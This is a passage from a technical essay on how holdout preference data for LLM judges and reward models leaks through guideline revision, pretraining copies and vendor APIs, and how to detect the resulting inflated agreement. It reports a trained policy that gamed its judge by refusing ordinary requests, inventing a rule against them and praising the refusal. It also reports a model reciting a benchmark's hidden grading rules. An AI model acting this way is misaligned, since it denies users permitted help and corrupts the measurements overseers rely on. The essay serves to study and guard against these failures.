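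Some revisions corrected real faults. When a response recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion excluding them. Other revisions seemed to copy whatever the responses contained. After one response opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that responses should give such a verdict right away. After reading the same responses, the experts, the public and five language models doing the same exercise all moved towards similar criteria, often based on features those responses already had.

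Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting to a few responses. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and then, if resources allow, return to look for faults. But they didn't test whether criteria from either stage led to more reliable scores. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

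### Specification or cheating

Many people who write guidelines would object to calling any of this a leak, because a leak reveals answers that already existed. If the guidelines don't mention brevity, the boiler pair may have no correct answer, only one labeller's guess about what the developers wanted. When the team adds a clause about brevity, it decides what the answer should be, much as a legislature amends a law after a case that nobody foresaw.

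Experienced practitioners also recommend revising guidelines. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* explains that guidelines can only approximate a clear judgment on every possible item, and that writing them requires familiarity with the data. Where the guidelines have gaps, labellers have to rely on their own judgment. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe the labelling scheme as a living document and recommend working in batches, with corrections between them. A team that never revised its guidelines after seeing failures would keep paying for labels based on guesswork, and would then train a reward model on them.

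This is a strong argument for revising guidelines, but it doesn't justify trusting the old holdout set afterwards. The clause may be right and may have improved the reward model, but the team can't use the 200 pairs to measure the improvement, because it chose the clause after seeing where the old model failed on them. The argument also weakens any claim of improvement on those pairs. If the boiler pair had no correct answer before the revision, the old model wasn't wrong to disagree with the original label, so agreeing with that label now isn't evidence of progress.

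People may need to see failures before they can write good guidelines, but those failures don't have to come from the holdout set. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguities and missing rules, and revised the guidelines before formal labelling began. Five people then labelled each item independently. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper cites as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is a weak test, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Still, revising the guidelines on pilot samples first is sound, because people's criteria can drift before any holdout score depends on them.

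A pilot won't reveal every gap. If a type of problem occurs in 1% of pairs, a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of 200 has an 87% chance. So a team will sometimes discover a serious gap only when it checks the holdout set. It should fix the guidelines, but it will need other pairs to measure the result.

The remaining disagreement is over how long criteria drift lasts. If criteria mostly settle after a pilot, a team loses little by fixing its guidelines before it collects the holdout set. If they change with every new model, as Shankar and colleagues expect, any fixed set of labels will gradually go out of date, even if nobody reads it. That would be a reason to collect fresh labels more often, but it would not make the old ones independent again.

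### Guidelines revised for language-model annotators

Language models can now label data by following guidelines written for people, and programs can revise those guidelines based on the models' mistakes. In experiments that do this, the correct labels stay fixed, so the process resembles tuning a judge prompt, and researchers can test whether a new clause helps on documents that weren't used to write it, provided they keep those documents separate.

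In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to mark and classify disease names in medical abstracts. The model labelled five sample abstracts, a program compared its answers with expert labels, and the model analysed the errors and updated the guidelines. In another version, a human expert made the revisions. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds.

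The score was 0.36 with a simple prompt, 0.46 with the original guidelines, 0.50 after the automatic revision and 0.58 after the human one. Compared with the original guidelines, the human revision raised the score for disease names used as modifiers, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families", from 0.22 to 0.51. But the score for phrases that combine several diseases fell from 0.42 to 0.07.

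The errors came from the five abstracts, but the paper doesn't state which documents were scored. For the combined phrases, every reported recall figure (the share of true names found) is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that the scored documents contained at least 20 such phrases. Five abstracts from this collection would contain only about 43 disease names of all kinds, so the researchers probably scored a larger set. It isn't clear whether that set included the five abstracts, or whether the human expert saw errors from the rest of it. The gains from revision, 0.04 and 0.12, may therefore be partly in-sample.

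A later experiment avoids this uncertainty. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) revised guidelines using errors from ten training documents in each of three medical datasets. They measured performance on 100 development documents and left the official test sets untouched. In each round, a language model explained the most common type of error, turned the explanation into a general rule with exceptions, and added the rule to the guidelines. When a revision did not improve the score on the ten documents, the program discarded it and stopped.

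On the 100 separate documents, giving the models the original human guidelines raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27. Refining the guidelines typically added another 0.01 to 0.03. The gains from refinement were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini, but not for DeepSeek, and the evidence for GPT-5 varied by dataset.

One of the inserted rules shows why success on the ten documents is a poor guide to performance on others. GPT-5 had missed seven mentions of general disease categories, many of them in lists of a patient's symptoms. Under the new rule, it had to mark each item in such a list, including lists after phrases like "characterized by". Missed mentions on the same ten documents fell from seven to one, but refinement also introduced new errors, including one in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation" in several organs. On the 100 separate documents,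 GPT-5's overall score on this dataset rose only from 0.73 to 0.76 after all the refinements. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a team that looked only at the seven original errors would have expected a much larger improvement.

These results are probably a better guide to how well clauses generalise than to the size of a leak in preference data. The experts had already settled strict conventions for marking disease names, whereas a clause about brevity may change which label counts as correct.

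### Testing a revised codebook

Social scientists have long dealt with the same problem in content analysis, where coders sort passages of text into categories by following written instructions. Krippendorff's guide to measuring coders' consistency, *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, starts from the principle that the investigator writes the instructions without reference to the texts that coders will apply them to. Coders then work independently on the same material. The investigator has to ignore any new codes they invent, except as suggestions for improving the instructions in later rounds.

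A codebook can improve as coders gain experience, but the revised version needs a new reliability test on texts that didn't prompt the revision. High agreement on the old texts could simply mean that the coders remember how the team settled the difficult cases.

Klie and colleagues advise working in batches, which makes this practical for preference data. Each revision takes effect at a known point, so a team can record which version of the guidelines applied to each label. It can use the early batches to find gaps in the guidelines and draw its holdout set from a batch labelled after the last revision. Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking, and found that few mentioned pilot studies or an iterative process. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether the pairs in a test set helped shape the guidelines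 used to label them.

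## Public release and the return of holdout pairs through pretraining

A team can record which version of its guidelines produced each label, but once it publishes the labelled pairs, it can't record who copies them. In the boiler example, the team published its 200 held-out pairs and later picked a judge whose pretraining text contained them. In more detail, the pairs could return in six steps:

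1. The team uploads a file to a dataset site. Each row contains a prompt, the response people preferred (in a column named "chosen") and the other response ("rejected").
2. Other developers copy the file into their own repositories or merge it into larger collections.
3. Papers and blog posts quote a few of the pairs and discuss why people preferred one response.
4. Someone gives the prompts to a language model and releases its answers as synthetic training data.
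5. A web crawler collects some of these pages, and a developer trains a base model on them. A base model is what pretraining produces, before any training on human judgments.
6. The team builds its next judge, reward model or policy from that base model.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people copy new benchmarks very quickly. Even a gated benchmark, which users must request access to, may enter training data through merged collections or another model's outputs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds teaching materials and solution write-ups to the possible routes. These copies remain even if the team later deletes its file.

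The developer at step 5 could search for known test sets and remove them, but may have little reason to. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, describes it as unclear whether removing benchmark text was in the developers' interest, since they would be comparing their models with others whose training data hadn't been extensively cleaned.

At step 6, the judge, the reward model and the policy may all start from the same base model. If that model memorised the pairs, the judge and the reward model may both match human labels they have already seen, so comparing the two won't reveal the memorisation. The policy may also reproduce the preferred responses to held-out prompts, which would make it look better on those prompts than on new ones.

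### Prompts, responses and labels

A judge can remember a verdict only if the leaked text linked the responses to the human label. Suppose its true agreement is 75% and it remembers the labels for a share $f$ of the pairs. Its measured agreement is then

$$0.75 + 0.25f,$$

because it would have got three quarters of the remembered pairs right anyway. If it remembers 40 of the 200 labels, measured agreement rises to 80%.

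Leaked prompts can make a model more familiar with the topics, but they don't show which response people preferred. Text that contains both responses without a label makes both of them familiar. However, developers often turn preference data into ordinary training text by keeping only the preferred responses. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) followed this standard practice when they trained a model to write preferred responses before training it to score pairs. If a base model's training text includes a file of only preferred responses, those responses will be more familiar to the model than the rejected ones, so the file leaks the labels even though it doesn't contain them.

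Researchers have studied this distinction mostly on other tasks. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large cleaned web crawl, for test data. The crawl contained from under 2% to over 50% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. For tasks where the answer is a text, it contained 2% to 25% of the answers.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who pretrained GPT-2 from scratch on text that included either test inputs alone or inputs with their labels. Contamination improved performance on all the tasks, though the benefit didn't grow steadily with the number of copies. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), code models saw test inputs and outputs separately, so they couldn't learn which output belonged to which input. Some of their scores rose and others fell.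 Leaking the link between a response and its label is therefore probably the most damaging, but leaked prompts may also do harm.

### RewardBench and the Skywork training data

The best-documented case in reward modelling is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its four main sections cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and contain 2,985 pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Lambert and colleagues built most of these pairs from existing public evaluations, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval for chat and HumanEvalPack for code. A fifth section reuses the test sets of older human preference datasets. Much of the benchmark's text had already been online for some time when they released it under an open licence.

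A few months later, the company Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them, one of which ranked first on RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team then told them about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes a user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that the model behind Magpie Ultra, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, had been trained on the prompts and was reproducing them. If so, this is a real example of steps 4 and 5 above. But some of RewardBench's sources contain prompts from popular training datasets such as Alpaca, so Llama could have learned the prompts without seeing RewardBench.

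A script from the RewardBench team looked for shared sequences of about 7 to 13 words:

| Preference dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

*Overlap with RewardBench, from Liu and colleagues.*

Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both reward models. The smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, although removing leaked data should normally lower a score.

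These gains are about the size of the sampling error (roughly half a point for a single score). Cleaning also left many benchmark prompts with a match. It removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 benchmark prompts still had one. When Skywork removed every matching pair, however, the scores hardly changed. The overlap evidently didn't give these reward models a large advantage, so a count of matching prompts is a poor measure of inflation.

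Magpie Ultra contained Llama's responses and another reward model's preferences, rather than RewardBench's responses and labels, so the result doesn't show that leaked labels are harmless. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected different preferences from those RewardBench measures, which would explain why removing them helped. Retraining also couldn't remove anything the underlying Llama and Gemma models had learned about RewardBench before Skywork used them.

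Skywork refined its data further and reached a score of 96.8, but it didn't release the improved models, partly because it couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting.

### New prompts for RewardBench 2

One way to avoid old leaks is to collect new prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from a part of WildChat that hadn't been released. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, gathered with the users' consent. The researchers selected prompts using automatic classifiers and manual checks, and confirmed that none overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations. They then generated new responses, mostly with language models. A reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, except in one section where each question has several correct answers.

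Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that removing prompts similar to the training data lowers scores. But the format also changed from picking the better of two responses to picking the best of four. A reward model that is right 90% of the time with two responses would be right only about 73% of the time with four if its three comparisons were independent, so the format change could account for most of the drop. The new questions were also meant to be harder.

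The original version of Skywork's larger reward model scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, and the version trained on cleaned data scored 75.3, so the small advantage from cleaning didn't carry over. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench, which can happen without leaked text.

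The new prompts are no longer private. Malik and colleagues promised to release the data under an open licence once their paper was accepted, and Auto-Rubric has already tested judges on it. The prompts remain unseen only by base models whose training text predates the release. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about a test set of altered RewardBench items. Altering the items reduced the risk of contamination at first, but the altered versions are fixed and can enter training data later.

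RewardBench 2 also relies less on human preference than its name suggests. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, and language models judge many of the factual answers. It tests accuracy, so it doesn't replace a set that records human preferences.

### What copies in pretraining do to scores

Experiments with deliberate leaks better show the size of the effect, though they use tasks with correct answers instead of preference pairs. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions.

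They measured the models' loss on the test set, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, and fitted the curve

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $R$ is the number of copies. As $C$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so $E(R)$ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Without any copies, $E$ was 3.594. With a single copy, almost every model had a loss below that figure. According to the fitted curve, then, one copy of the test set improved prediction of its text more than unlimited training on clean text would have.

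That conclusion depends on extrapolating a curve fitted to models with at most 344 million parameters, far smaller than current ones. It also concerns how well the models predict the text, and one copy didn't help them solve the problems. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of clean models, but it rose sharply at around 100. The benefit disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics.

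Preference labels might need fewer copies in the pretraining data to affect a model's output. To give a memorised answer to a MATH problem, a model has to reproduce a solution that can run to hundreds of words, while a judge only has to write "A" or "B", so even weak memorisation might be enough to change its verdict.

Real leaks, however, make up a far smaller share of the training text than the copies in the experiment did. For the largest model in the experiment, one copy of the test set made up about one in every 5,000 training tokens. If the 200 pairs had 1,000 tokens each, one copy in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would make up one in every 50 million. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect, although larger models gained more from a given number of copies.

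Further training after pretraining can bring back a hidden leak in judges and reward models. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) trained four existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens each. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MBPP (coding problems). The contaminated models did better at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of this training.

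The contaminated models' advantage returned when the researchers trained both versions further on clean examples of the same tasks. After either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, or reinforcement learning, the contaminated models were generally 2 to 4 points ahead. GSM8K has only about 1,300 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of this size for a single model, but most of the gaps favored the contaminated models. The advantage was limited to the leaked tests after fine-tuning but partly carried over to related tests after reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement from reinforcement learning was probably real.

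Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning made their most contaminated models worse at predicting the test text, apparently because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. The two experiments used different models, amounts of leaked text and measures, so the effect of further training probably depends on the circumstances. Training a reward model is also further training, so a reward model could show signs of a leak even if its base model shows none, though neither experiment tested this.

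### Base models that write out test sets

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a continuation test to look for leaks in released base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, including any options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the input.

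The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one of the problems, and 80% of GSM8K. They then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval written out | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
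| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

*Averages over 20 benchmarks, from Benchleaking Is Accelerating.*

ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. It would probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so the loss doesn't measure how much the leak inflated its score. The test can also miss leaks, since a model may recognise an answer that it can't write out word for word. ERNIE wrote out only 6% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval but has different reference solutions.

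The HumanEval result also matters for reward models, because 984 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which extends HumanEval's problems to six programming languages. In each pair, the better response is a correct program and the worse one has a bug. A base model that has memorised HumanEval's solutions could therefore recognise many of the correct Python programs without having seen RewardBench, although nobody seems to have measured this.

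Grading rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and a hidden test checks the range of each of the four voices. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, though the task didn't state them. While solving tasks, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A team that publishes its rubric with its holdout pairs runs a similar risk, because a later policy may start training with the judge's criteria already learned.

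### Reward models that memorise human labels

The closest measurement on preference labels comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who studied direct leakage. They used two datasets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They measured memorisation as

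$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice.

After three passes through the data, the reward models had memorised most of their training pairs but got only 63% and 69% of held-out pairs right on the two datasets, slightly worse than the 65% and 72% after one pass. Reward models can learn individual human labels without getting better at predicting new ones.

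Memorisation made the most difference where people's choices went against the reward models' tendencies. The models tended to favour longer responses and responses that did what the user asked. On one dataset, the pairs they judged correctly only after training on them were often ones where people had preferred a very short answer. If leaked labels have the same effect, they will correct the judge's verdicts mainly on the pairs that would have exposed its faults.

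These were small reward models trained directly on labelled pairs, so the experiment can't show what a few scraped copies in pretraining would do. No published experiment seems to have added labelled preference pairs to pretraining text and then measured a judge's agreement. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) used a suitable design for machine translation, adding the original sentences alone, the translations alone, or both. An experiment on preference data could similarly add prompts alone, responses alone, or complete labelled pairs.

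### Sending pairs to a commercial model

A holdout set can also get into training data before anyone publishes it. To use a commercial model as a judge, a team has to send the vendor every held-out prompt and both responses. The team usually doesn't send the label, unless it uses the pair as a few-shot example or an engineer pastes a pair the judge got wrong into a chat window and asks for a better judge prompt.

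Balloccu and colleagues measured this kind of exposure in ChatGPT's first year. They reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models and found that 90 had used the ChatGPT website. In those 90 studies, researchers submitted about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the labels. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the website, but not on data sent through its API or business products. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the 90 teams had done so.

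The 4.7 million figure counts what OpenAI could have used for training, whether or not it did. Such data would be hard to filter out because researchers often add instructions around test items or reword them. Vendors can change their terms and may treat consumer and business accounts differently, so a team needs to check the terms for its own account before sending any held-out pairs.

### Canary strings

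Dataset makers can help developers filter out test data by adding a canary string, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. A developer can then discard any training document that contains the string. If a finished model can produce the string, some text containing it was probably in the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, made the practice popular. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers know about them and choose to act on them.

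Many developers evidently don't filter out documents that contain canary strings. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reliably produce the BIG-bench canary string, and concludes that Google probably trained on a wide range of benchmark data. Users had earlier obtained the string from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the model suspected in the Skywork case.

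The conclusion about Google is stronger than the evidence supports. Blog posts and discussions about benchmarks also contain the string, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions. According to a Google employee, the company searches for the benchmark questions themselves and removes text that contains them, whether or not the string is there. This would also remove copies that have lost the string, but only if the developer has the questions.

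A model that can't produce the canary string may still have been trained on the data. Someone who copies a pair into a paper will probably leave the string out, and synthetic data based on the prompts won't contain it either. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for less obvious traces, but checking for a canary string is much easier.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has an unusually precise checking procedure. It first looks for an exact copy of its 28-character string, ignoring capital letters and differences in spacing. It then looks for near matches, using

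$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)},$$

where $t$ is the string, $w$ is a stretch of the model's output and $\mathrm{lev}$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. With 28 characters, one wrong character gives a similarity of about 0.96.

The same string appears in the public repository and on every item of an unpublished test set. The designers argue that if a model produces the string and its developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But anyone can crawl a public repository, so it would be hard to rule out that source. A team that publishes some of its preference pairs and keeps others private can avoid this ambiguity by giving each group its own string. It should also put the string in every row, because people often copy a dataset's rows without its description.

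## What a leaked holdout set hides and how to detect the leak

The team that tried 50 judge prompts on its 200 held-out pairs ended up with a judge whose measured agreement was 82% but whose true agreement was 75%. Suppose the team keeps using the set as an alarm, and will stop training and repair the judge if measured agreement falls to 72% or lower. In later rounds it changes the judge for ordinary reasons, such as moving it to a cheaper model, and each round lowers true agreement by 2 points.

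| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True agreement | 75% | 73% | 71% | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Measured on the leaked set | 82% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% | 72% |

*Expected values in an invented example, if the inflation stays at 7 points.*

An independent set would typically trigger the alarm in round 2, but the leaked set doesn't trigger it until round 5, when true agreement has fallen to 65%. The policy therefore trains for three extra rounds on a judge that fails the standard the team set in advance. Changing the model behind the judge might reduce the inflation in measured agreement, unless the inflation comes from the rubric.

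The team won't see the problem in the usual training metrics either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed rubric. Scores from a separate, more trusted evaluation peaked and then fell, while the training reward kept rising.

Scores on a reused test set can also keep improving while performance elsewhere gets worse. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had AI agents write algorithms for finding patterns in DNA and scored every version on the same 15 items. In one run, the score on 53 separate items rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept optimising for the 15. This was the steepest fall in the experiment, and reuse may not explain all of it because the two sets contained different kinds of items.

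### Higher agreement without higher accuracy

When the same revised guidelines shape both the judge and the human labels, agreement can rise even if both become less accurate. Suppose 40 of the 200 pairs offer a short and a long reply to an everyday request, and the users who made the requests prefer the short one half the time. At first, the labellers and the judge consider each case separately. Each picks the reply the user prefers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases.

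The team then adds a clause saying that shorter is better, and the judge and the labellers all follow it. Their agreement on these pairs rises to 100%, which adds about 8 points to agreement on the full set. But they now each pick the user's favourite only 50% of the time.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measure a similar problem among language models. Two models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers look at shared failures instead. For models $i$ and $j$ on $T$ tasks, they start from

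$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\right),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if a model fails a task and $p$ is its expected failure rate on tasks of that difficulty. A positive value means that the models fail together more often than independent models would. Across 18 models, a version that gives more weight to easy tasks had a correlation of about 0.5 with judges' tendency to endorse wrong answers.

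This method needs tasks with checkable answers, which most preference pairs lack. For the clause on short replies, the team would have to ask people who hadn't read the guidelines, ideally the users themselves.

### Leakage and staleness

A holdout set can also mislead because it is out of date. Its pairs contain responses from earlier models, and training changes how the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this problem for reward models. As the policy's responses stop resembling those the reward model was trained on, the reward model's scores keep rising while human-judged quality stagnates or falls. Unlimited data from the old policy wouldn't solve this, because the reward model that best fits the old responses generally isn't the best one for the new ones.

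*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) explains that in repeated rounds of training, the current policy generates the data for the next reward model. Developers can train that model on the latest batch alone or together with earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares these two approaches, among other options. A fixed holdout set isn't updated between rounds, so if the judge doesn't change either, measured agreement will be the same in every round, whatever the policy writes.

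*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a score on older responses can reveal. The researchers used a large language model in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. On 738 test examples, a judge that scored responses directly, using rubrics, had a chance-corrected agreement with the large model of 89.7 out of 100, and a judge that reasoned before scoring had 89.3.

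Policies trained on the first judge earned high rewards from it but poor scores from the large model. Policies trained on the second judge scored well with both that judge and the large model, but one of them did so by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. These failures can happen without a leak, because a judge can do well on ordinary responses and still fail on strange ones that appear only later in training.

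Labels can go out of date too. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, had two new language-model judges categorize 500 coding sessions that older models had already labeled. The new judges agreed with each other on 376 sessions, but their shared label matched the older one on only 101 of those.

A team can separate leakage from staleness by collecting two fresh samples, both with new prompts from the original source and labelled under the same guidelines. The models that wrote the old pairs write the responses for one sample, and the current policy writes them for the other.

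| Pairs | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| Old holdout set | 82% |
| New prompts, responses from the original models | 75% |
| New prompts, responses from the current policy | 70% |

*An invented example.*

The first drop, of 7 points, reflects leakage or luck on the old pairs. The second, of 5 points, reflects staleness.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for staleness without new labels by giving each old pair the weight

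$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)},$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the probability that a policy writes response A to the prompt. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. They use the weights to train reward models, but a team could also apply them to a holdout set. With only 200 pairs, a handful might carry most of the weight, and the calculation would do nothing about a leak because it uses the same labels.

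### Testing the judge on a fresh sample

The simplest test for a leak is to freeze the judge, collect new pairs in the same way as the old ones, and run the judge on them once. To detect a shortfall of $\delta$ from a fixed reported score, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $p$ is the judge's true agreement. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of that size.

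| Shortfall from the reported score | Fresh pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
| 7 points | 300 |
| 5 points | 590 |
| 3.6 points | 1,130 |

*Approximate numbers for a true agreement of 75%.*

With 300 fresh pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the test detects a problem if the judge scores below about 77%. A judge with a true agreement of 75% will score below that threshold four times out of five. The last row shows the inflation expected from choosing among 50 similar prompts, which 300 pairs are usually too few to detect.

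These numbers are for a test of whether the judge achieves the reported 82%, taken as a fixed value. The team may instead want to test whether the judge's scores on the old set and the fresh sample really differ. That is harder because the 82% is itself an estimate from only 200 pairs, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the power falls from 80% to about 47%. Even with unlimited fresh pairs, the power would reach only about 73%, because the noise in the old score would remain.

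So a team can often show that it shouldn't rely on the 82% without being able to show that a leak caused the problem, because the judge may have been lucky on the old pairs. Knowing that the 82% is unreliable is usually enough to decide whether to keep training.

A fresh sample can expose inflation from any of the routes, but it doesn't identify which one. It also can't reveal a mistake in the guidelines if labellers use the same guidelines for the new pairs. If the new pairs are harder than the old ones, the judge's score will fall even without a leak.

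### Comparing old and new prompts on both sets

The team can account for a difference in difficulty between the two sets of pairs by running both the original judge prompt and the tuned one on each set.

| Judge prompt | Holdout set | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 70% |
| Tuned | 82% | 72% |
| Gain | 7 points | 2 points |

*An invented example in which the fresh pairs are harder.*

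Tuning improved the score by 7 points on the old pairs and 2 on the fresh ones, so about 5 points of the gain did not carry over. The tuned prompt's full 10-point drop, from 82% to 72%, probably overstates the inflation, because the original prompt also scores 5 points lower on the fresh pairs. Nobody tuned the original prompt on the old pairs, so its drop probably means the fresh pairs are harder.

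This comparison can also be more precise, because pairs on which both prompts give the same verdict don't affect the gain. If the prompts differ on a share $c$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the gain is roughly $\sqrt{c/n}$. With $c = 10\%$, the standard error is 2.2 points on the 200 old pairs and 1.8 on 300 new ones. The difference between the two gains then has a standard error of 2.9 points, down from 3.7. If a 7-point gain were entirely spurious, the test would detect this about 68% of the time.

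The extra precision disappears if tuning changes many verdicts. Mitra and Mahmud call the number of items that switch between right and wrong "churn". In their hearsay experiments, the score changed by one item, but 27% to 35% of the test items switched. With a churn of 30%, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of 5 points.

The comparison can't detect a leak that helps both prompts equally, such as the judge's base model having memorised the labels during pretraining. It also works only if the team wrote the original prompt before reading the pairs and still has a copy.

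### Using other judges as a control

A team can also run several unrelated judges on both sets, with prompts that nobody tuned on the holdout pairs. If they all score about 5 points lower on the fresh sample, the new pairs are probably harder. If only the team's own judge scores lower, a leak is more likely.

Weng and colleagues ran into the problem this control addresses when they found that 56 of the 200 sessions in their held-out set overlapped with their training records. Without those sessions, their judges' scores were 1.5 to 3.8 points lower. The drop looks like the effect of a leak, but difficulty probably explains some of it, because the overlapping sessions were also easier for a system that had never seen them.

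Controls also help with searches for memorised text. On one test set, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that each of the four base models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of the items, including two models that had memorised almost nothing elsewhere. The researchers advise against reading these matches as evidence of leakage.

Kochelka and colleagues gave the tuned prompt itself to other models. This is not a substitute, because a rule that reveals held-out answers will raise every model's score.

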